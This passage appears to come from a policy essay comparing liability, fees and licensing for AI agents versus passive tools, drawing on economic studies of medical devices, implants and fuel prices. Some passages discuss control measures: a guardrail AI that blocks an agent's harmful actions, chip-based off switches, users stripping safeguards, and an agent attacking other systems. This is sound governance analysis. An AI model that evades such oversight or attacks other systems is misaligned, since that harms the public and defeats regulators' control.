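When liability has affected research, firms have most often responded by improving the product they already sell. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s. At the sample's average level, liability costs raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%. The effect was positive at low and moderate liability costs and negative at very high ones. It was stronger for research on products than for research on how to make them, as one would expect if firms were trying to make their products safer.

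The comparison was between different firms, so something else about the firms with high liability costs might explain their research. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later studied what happened after some states limited the liability of doctors, who buy and use medical devices. Patents for medical devices fell significantly in those states, probably because doctors had less reason to pay for devices that prevented injuries. If fear of lawsuits had been holding back new technology, patents should have risen. In another study, Galasso and Luo found that news coverage of accidents with CT scanners led to more innovation across the industry, especially in features that reduced radiation risk. Publicity may have mattered more there than the prospect of damages.

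In their largest study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo tracked 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced mass litigation, with a total of about 215,000 individual cases. In a typical year without litigation, a firm had a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device in the affected category. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Rivals in the same category also introduced fewer devices, though the drop was half as large.

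Measured by patents, the firms did at least as much research as before, and a larger share of it concerned safety. The rate of new devices returned to its earlier level about two years after the litigation ended. For devices introduced during and after the lawsuits, a smaller share of reported problems involved injuries or deaths, although the data don't include how many patients used each device.

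To check that lawsuits caused the slowdown, Galasso and Luo used the fact that the US Food and Drug Administration kept 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database hidden from the public between 1999 and 2019. Only public reports made lawsuits more likely, so some devices escaped litigation for reasons unrelated to their safety. Estimates based on this difference gave an even larger drop in new products.

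This is close to a developer holding back an agent while continuing to develop it. The device makers seem to have waited partly because a plaintiff might use a safer new design as evidence that the old one was defective, whereas OpenAI and Character.AI changed their chatbots while suits against them were pending. Neither pattern is a switch to a different technology, because making a hip implant last longer or monitoring an agent better leaves the kind of product unchanged.

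### Leaving the field

Liability can also drive firms out of a market. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont supplied the polymers for many medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed, so patients sued DuPont, which had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including products with no record of trouble.

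Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the results would reflect the loss of suppliers rather than the failures of those implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. US firms cut back more than foreign firms, which had better access to foreign polymers. Little of the lost research appears to have moved to other devices. The suppliers' own polymer research didn't decline, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

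Like DuPont, an AI developer supplies a general-purpose input to many smaller companies, some of which couldn't pay for a serious accident. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might withdraw for the same reason. But a leading AI developer can't give up agents as easily as DuPont could give up implants, which brought in very little of its revenue. It would more likely refuse particular customers, such as a startup that wanted to build an agent for hospitals, and keep selling coding agents to everyone else.

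Several US producers stopped making vaccines in the 1970s and 1980s for a related reason. Galasso and Luo cite research that attributes their exit to an imbalance between profits and liability. A vaccine worth $500 million a year to the public might earn its maker only $10 million. If the maker expects to pay $15 million in claims, it will leave the market, even though the vaccine does far more good than harm. In 1986 Congress created a no-fault fund for people injured by childhood vaccines, partly to keep the remaining producers in business.

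The imbalance currently runs the other way for agents, so exit is plausible mainly for products with modest sales and serious risks. Even then, a developer that stopped making agents wouldn't necessarily put the money into tools. After the polymer suppliers withdrew, medicine got fewer new implants and no alternative technology that did the same job.

### Moving to a different technology

Graded liability depends on firms switching to another technology that does much the same job, and the best evidence of such a switch comes from how firms respond to fuel prices. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues collected patents by firms in the car industry across 80 countries over several decades. They counted patents for internal combustion engines as dirty and those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean. They found that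 firms facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

A price on harm can change what an industry invents, as well as how much. Some of the change was probably only partial, since hybrid cars still burn fuel. The closest equivalent in AI might be an agent that asks for approval more often.

The study also found that firms that had worked on dirty technology tended to stay with it, as did firms surrounded by others doing the same. This supports the main assumption of the energy model, and it suggests that companies that have already built their staff, software and customer base around agents will be hard to redirect. A startup that has never sold an agent may respond more to a price on harm than Anthropic would.

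Fuel prices also avoid most of the problems that weaken liability. A driver pays for fuel every week, whether or not anything goes wrong. The price is public, it applies to every brand of car, and no manufacturer can escape it by going bankrupt. Buyers therefore want cars that use less fuel, and carmakers can see that demand in their sales figures. A developer, by contrast, can only guess at its liability for a catastrophe and may never have to pay it. An annual fee on agents, like the one Trout proposes for catastrophic risk, would work more like a fuel tax than damages do, so the car study is better evidence for a fee than for lawsuits.

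The lawsuits over medical devices provide only weak evidence of such a switch. Device makers that were sued introduced somewhat more products in the same medical specialty, but not in the categories most similar to the one targeted by the lawsuits. The new products mostly met different needs. An AI developer that behaved the same way might respond to lawsuits over shopping agents by putting more effort into coding agents.

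### Who would pay for research on tools

Damages go to victims and their lawyers, so liability makes agents less attractive without giving toolmakers any money for research. A fee on agents would raise money that a government could spend on research into tools. In the running example, the correct fee for the agent's uncollectable harm is $4.5 billion a year. As long as some firms kept selling agents and paying the fee, the revenue could finance the kind of subsidy that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. If every firm switched to tools, the revenue would disappear, but by then tools might no longer need the subsidy.

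Some research of this kind already has private support. In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. It started with about $30 million from donors, an amount Anthropic took in every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. LawZero is some evidence that researchers would take up this work if more money were available, but it isn't evidence that liability moves research, because its funding was philanthropic.

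LawZero also shows how hard it is to help tools without helping agents. Bengio has suggested that a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail, predicting whether an agent's planned action would be harmful and blocking it if so. If that worked, it would make agents safer and easier to sell, and lower their makers' expected liability. To favor tools specifically, a government would have to choose research that agent developers can't readily use. One candidate is research on keeping a capable model passive when someone tries to turn it into an agent. Aguirre's exemption for passive models depends on this, and a company that sells agents has little reason to pay for it.

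## What licensing adds to liability

Licensing requires a firm to get official permission before it trains or releases a system. This can restrain the firm even if no victim would sue and the firm could not pay damages, so licensing might fill gaps that liability leaves. But it relies on officials to judge risks that the developer may understand better than they do.

### Four tests for choosing between them

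*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares liability and regulation using four tests: whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for all the harm it might cause, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability is better when the firm knows more, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to reduce the risk, but regulation is better when the firm can't pay or can escape suit.

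Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that regulators check firms whether or not anyone has been harmed, while under negligence a court examines a firm's conduct only after an accident. Suppose 1,000 AI tools are on the market, and each has a 1% chance of causing a lawsuit in a given year. Reviewing every tool at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, while an average of ten lawsuits at $5 million each would cost $50 million.

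The agent in the running example, by contrast, has an expected catastrophe cost of $5 billion a year. With four releases a year and reviews at $10 million each, the reviews are worth their cost if they lower the chance of catastrophe by just 0.8%, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,008.

| Test | Tool, ordinary harms | Agent, ordinary harms | Agent, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Developer and users | Developer | Nobody knows much |
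| Can a developer with $500 billion pay? | Yes | Yes | Only a tenth |
| Can it escape suit? | Sometimes, when losses are small | More often, when several agents interact | Perhaps, if nobody can trace the cause |
| Which system is cheaper to run? | Liability | Liability | Liability, but reviews cost little compared with the harm |
| Better system | Liability | Mostly liability | Licensing |

The developer's knowledge advantage over the government is smallest for catastrophes. The developer knows its model better than any official does, but it has never seen the model cause a disaster, and the government may know more about threats such as which terrorist groups are trying to make a weapon.

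Shavell thinks societies have broadly been sensible to leave everyday accidents to liability and to regulate major hazards to health and the environment directly. By the same reasoning, AI that could cause a catastrophe needs a license even if it is a tool. Aguirre accepts this in a note to his plan, saying that an expert virology system should probably face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive.

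### Why both together can beat either alone

A regulator that sets one safety standard for a whole industry will require too much of some firms and too little of others. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), regulation has this problem because the regulator doesn't know each firm's risk, while liability deters too little because some firms are never sued or can't pay for all the harm they cause.

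The earlier example of three levels of care shows how licensing and liability can be combined. Spending nothing on care leaves a 10% chance of an accident, spending $1 million leaves 5%, and spending $3 million leaves 2%. Suppose an accident would do $40 million of harm at half the firms and $100 million at the other half, and the regulator can't tell which firms are which. Half the firms in each group can pay for all the harm, and the rest have only $10 million.

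| Rule | Average cost of care and accidents per firm |
|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $5.5 million |
| Required spending of $1 million, no liability | $4.5 million |
| Required spending of $3 million, no liability | $4.4 million |
| Required spending of $1 million, plus strict liability | $4.25 million |
| Best possible | $4 million |

Under liability alone, the poor firms spend nothing on care. A $3 million requirement would correct this, but the less dangerous firms would then spend more than is worthwhile. If a $1 million requirement is combined with liability, the poor firms take some care, and the rich, dangerous firms choose to spend $3 million because they would have to pay for an accident. The best requirement is therefore lower when liability is also in force.

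*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. Under negligence, a firm that is unsure what a court will demand may take too little care, like the firm described earlier that spent $1 million instead of $3 million. A legal minimum stops the firm from taking that gamble. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the proof needs one mild extra assumption.

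This argument applies to negligence, so under Aguirre's tiers it mainly concerns toolmakers. The maker of a highly capable general agent would be strictly liable, so it wouldn't have to guess how much care a court expects.

### When developers are more optimistic than society

Developers may believe that their products are safer than other people think. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a regulator should do if it can't observe those beliefs. In their model, a developer has designed an AI system that may harm people who don't use it, and the harm grows with the number of users. The developer can release the system to everyone immediately or try it on a limited group first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it exposes society to more harm. After the trial, the developer can sell the system to everyone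 or withdraw it.

A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs works like strict liability with full payment. If the developer and society agree about the risk, the developer runs the right trial and makes the right release decision. But an optimistic developer underestimates what it will have to pay. The firm in the running example makes this mistake when it puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 and builds the agent.

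The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. That corrects the developer's estimate of the damage, but the developer will still be too hopeful about what a trial will show, and so will run too large a trial. Let Λ be the future benefit expected from learning about the system, divided by the expected net loss from using it during the trial, with both measured per person. If the chance of learning equals the square root of the share of the population in the trial, the model's formula for the best share is

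(Λ / 2)²

Suppose the regulator estimates Λ at 0.4, but the developer expects twice the future benefit and so estimates it at 0.8. The regulator would want 4% of the population in the trial and the developer would want 16%. In a country of 100 million people, that is 4 million users for the regulator and 16 million for the developer.

To correct this with a tax, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is. Asking wouldn't help, because the correct tax is lower for pessimists, so every developer would claim to be one. A single tax rate based on average optimism would leave some trials too large and others too small.

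A regulator can solve the problem by limiting the number of users, without knowing what any developer believes. If the limit is 4 million, for example, every developer that wants at least that many users will release its system to exactly 4 million. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this two-step policy reaches the social optimum, even if developers couldn't pay for all the harm they do.

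However, they measure that optimum using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will keep good products off the market. Their case against taxes also applies only to setting the size of the trial. In their model, even a simple tax leads to the right final decision, because the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial system and take all the revenue from a harmful one. An annual fee on agents, based on the government's own risk estimate, could therefore still steer a firm that disagreed with the estimate.

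Trials also reveal little about rare catastrophes. If the agent's yearly 1-in-1,000 risk is proportional to the number of users, a one-year trial on 4% of users has a 1-in-25,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. So the regulator would need other evidence, such as tests in which experts try to make the system fail. And if a single copy could do irreversible damage, even a small trial might be too dangerous. When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues' best policy is to approve or forbid the system at the start.

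### Why an earlier version favored liability

The first version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) concluded instead that approval alone fails. In that model, the developer and society agree about the risk, but the developer chooses how novel a system to design. A more novel system is worth more to users but has less predictable effects on everyone else. The developer knows the regulator may reject the product, but still designs something too risky because it doesn't pay for the harm that approved products do.

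Liability solves this if the developer can pay in full. If damages can't exceed the developer's revenue, the regulator must also require a trial. In this version, a trial reveals the harm exactly. If the developer learns that its system would do more harm than the system earns, it has nothing to gain from selling the system and withdraws it. Combining liability with a required trial reaches the optimum whenever a trial is worth its cost, without requiring the developer to get approval.

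The September 2024 revision added an assumption of disagreement about the risk. It recommended testing with approval, but conceded that developers might still choose the wrong level of innovation. The 2026 version assumes that the developer has already designed the system. Testing and approval can then reach the optimum because there is no design choice left to distort.

The 2023 version is more relevant here because whether to build an agent or a tool is a design choice. Suppose the firm in the running example must decide what to develop before it applies for a license. A tool would certainly get one and earn $3 billion a year before liability. An agent would earn $7 billion but has only a 60% chance of approval, and the firm would earn nothing if the regulator refused. An approved agent is safer than the average agent, with an expected harm of $1 billion a year from ordinary accidents and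 $2 billion from catastrophes.

| Rule | Expected yearly profit, agent | Expected yearly profit, tool | The firm develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | $4.2 billion | $3 billion | Agent |
| Approval and liability, firm can pay in full | $2.4 billion | $2.75 billion | Tool |
| Approval and liability, firm has $500 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.8 billion | Agent |

Adding liability changes the choice only if the firm can pay. The 2023 model avoids this problem because its trials reveal all the harm in advance, which no real trial would do for a rare catastrophe. Approval alone would steer the firm to the tool if the regulator approved fewer than 43% of agents. Even a rate that low wouldn't be enough if the firm could quickly turn a rejected agent into a tool, because it would then lose little by applying for approval of the agent first. To influence what firms develop, a regulator may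 have to require permission before training.

### Which should come first

Aguirre would start with liability because he thinks regulation will take too long. The EU's AI Act came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed, and he expects the industry to oppose any regulation that would really constrain it. But he writes that ultimately "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk". He wants AI to have a powerful regulator, as aviation and medicines do, with requirements that depend on how many of his three properties a system has.

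| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Approved safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk, plus safeguards such as a permanent off switch |
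| Above the caps on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A capable, general but passive tool would also need an approved safety case, so licensing would favor it over an agent only to the extent that the tool's requirements were easier to meet. For now they would be much easier, because nobody can guarantee the safety of a highly capable general agent.

Aguirre also suggests that following the regulations could eventually exempt a developer from strict liability. That would remove the incentive the 2023 model relies on. A licensed developer that took ordinary care would pay nothing for any harm its agent still caused, as in the first row of the profit table above. The plan would then depend on the agency refusing to license most agents.

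Weil wants liability to remain the main instrument. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. As Weil describes their view, they doubt that tort law can handle very large harms or develop as fast as AI, and they worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. They also fear that the threat of damages would not deter some developers.

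Weil replies that regulators know too little to do better. They understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. A developer that expects to pay for harm will adopt the obviously worthwhile precautions without a rule. It will also look for precautions that nobody has thought of yet, which a regulator can't write into a rule. Weil accepts that juries would struggle to estimate the risk of a catastrophe when setting punitive damages, but a regulator has to make a similar estimate before it can learn anything from an accident.

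This is a strong objection to detailed safety rules but a weaker one to licensing. An agency that asks for a safety case makes the developer supply the knowledge, and can refuse a license if the case is unconvincing. The agency doesn't have to know how to build a safe agent, but it does have to recognize a bad argument, which may be hard when the developer employs most of the experts. Juries have the benefit of hindsight, but this is an advantage only if a smaller accident comes before a larger one.

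Weil and Aguirre agree that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Aguirre concludes that governments should forbid the most dangerous systems until someone can show they are safe, while Weil would make developers bear the risk because, in his view, no rules short of a global ban could guarantee safety. In the running example, Aguirre's approach is safer if the firm has only $500 billion and no warning comes before the catastrophe, because damages then do little to restrain the firm.

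Weil responds to the complaint that courts move slowly by arguing that legislatures should set the liability rules in advance. He also wants to require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, so that an overconfident developer has to convince a more cautious insurer. Guerreiro and colleagues later modeled this kind of optimism.

Weil concedes that tort law cannot reach some harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that, so he thinks some direct regulation of openly published models may be justified. Developers may also need government rules and help to protect their models from foreign intelligence services.

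### How licensing can fail

Licensing may come too late. At Anthropic's recent pace of about one model every three months, a developer would release 14 models in the time the EU took to bring its AI Act into force. But a liability law has to pass the same legislature and may face the same opposition. Aguirre notes that most AI companies opposed California's SB 1047, which he considered a light measure. Liability's main advantage is that a short statute can change what developers expect before a licensing agency has hired staff. Once a licensing system is running, it acts faster than liability, because refusing a license takes effect immediately, while a damages suit may take years.

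An agency may also come to serve the companies it regulates (regulatory capture). Guerreiro and colleagues' 2024 revision describes a model by Callander and Li in which established firms know more than the regulator about a new technology. The regulator and these firms both benefit from the status quo, so their interests are fairly close and the regulator can get reliable information from the firms. New competitors have nothing to lose and push for approval whenever it would profit them, which makes information less reliable. An AI regulator might therefore get its most reliable information from the few companies it most needs to control.

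Compliance costs could also protect those companies. A $50 million safety case would equal about 0.3% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue but exceed the yearly revenue that Trout reported for Mistral. Political influence can weaken liability too, as the proposed Illinois shield for developers showed.

The agency will sometimes misclassify systems. Aguirre warns that improving one of his three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The agency could therefore license a passive model that users can turn into an agent. He wants regulators to assume that users of a widely available model will remove any safeguard they can. That assumption would reduce this error but lead the agency to refuse more harmless tools.

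Wrongly refusing a license is costly too. Suppose a particular agent would earn $7 billion a year and do only $1 billion of harm. Under strict liability, if the developer knew this, it would sell the agent and make $6 billion. If a cautious agency refused the license, the developer would sell the tool instead and make $2.75 billion. Strict liability without tiers avoids this error because the developer doesn't have to convince anyone, but for the same reason it lets an overconfident developer release a dangerous agent.

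A national license can't stop development abroad. Aguirre criticizes the EU's AI Act because it exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American companies, and limits what developers may deploy in Europe but not what they may build elsewhere. A country can at least refuse to let a foreign developer sell there, even if the developer has no local assets for a court to seize. Aguirre proposes wider control through the specialized chips that advanced AI needs. A chip could perform a set amount of computation and then stop until it received new permission, which a regulator could withhold to halt a model. Few companies make these chips, but the plan would still need an international agreement that includes the United States and China.

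Guerreiro and colleagues found in the 2023 version of their paper that countries can regulate AI separately if the harm stays within their borders. In that case, liability is enough if developers can pay damages in full. If they can't, each country must also require testing. If one country's AI can harm people in another, the countries generally need to cooperate.

### Court orders and proof of funds

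A legislature can also choose something between pure liability and full licensing. Aguirre's liability law would let a judge order a developer to stop training or running a system that clearly endangers the public. Unlike damages, such an order can come before anyone is hurt, it works against a developer that couldn't pay, and a developer can't accept it as a cost of winning a race. In the earlier race example, a court order would take away the whole $14 billion premium.

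A judge can act only if someone brings a case, and outsiders may not know what a developer is training. Courts also usually want strong evidence of a serious and imminent danger before they stop a business. An agent's past attacks on other companies' systems might be enough, but a model's 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster probably wouldn't be. Requiring developers to register large training runs would make dangerous projects easier to detect, and a statute could lower the standard of proof.

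Weil's insurance requirement amounts to a license that requires proof of funds. A developer could release a dangerous model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors supplied enough capital to pay for any harm it caused. Officials would set the required amount but wouldn't have to decide whether the model was safe. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation.

The policy's effect depends on how much money developers must set aside. A $20 billion requirement would mostly exclude poorly funded startups, as compulsory insurance would. No developer could set aside the $3.2 trillion needed to make the firm in the running example choose the tool, so requiring that much would amount to a ban on agents.

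| Measure | Failures of liability it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Court order to halt | Inability to pay, slow damages, a prize larger than the damages | Nobody detects the danger or can prove it |
| License conditional on proof of funds | Inability to pay up to the required amount, and optimism if an insurer sets the price | Larger catastrophes, or a prize worth more than the deposit |
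| Required testing with liability | Limited assets, if tests reveal the harm | Tests miss rare catastrophes |
| Approval before release | Inability to pay, escape from suit, developers' optimism | The agency misjudges the system, or the developer uses the agent internally |
| Approval before training | The same, plus research on dangerous agents | Errors made before the system exists, and development abroad |

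Internal use matters because a developer can profit from an agent without selling it, such as by having it write code for the next model. A license for release wouldn't restrict internal use, but Aguirre's rules would, because they require developers to get approval before training the most dangerous systems.
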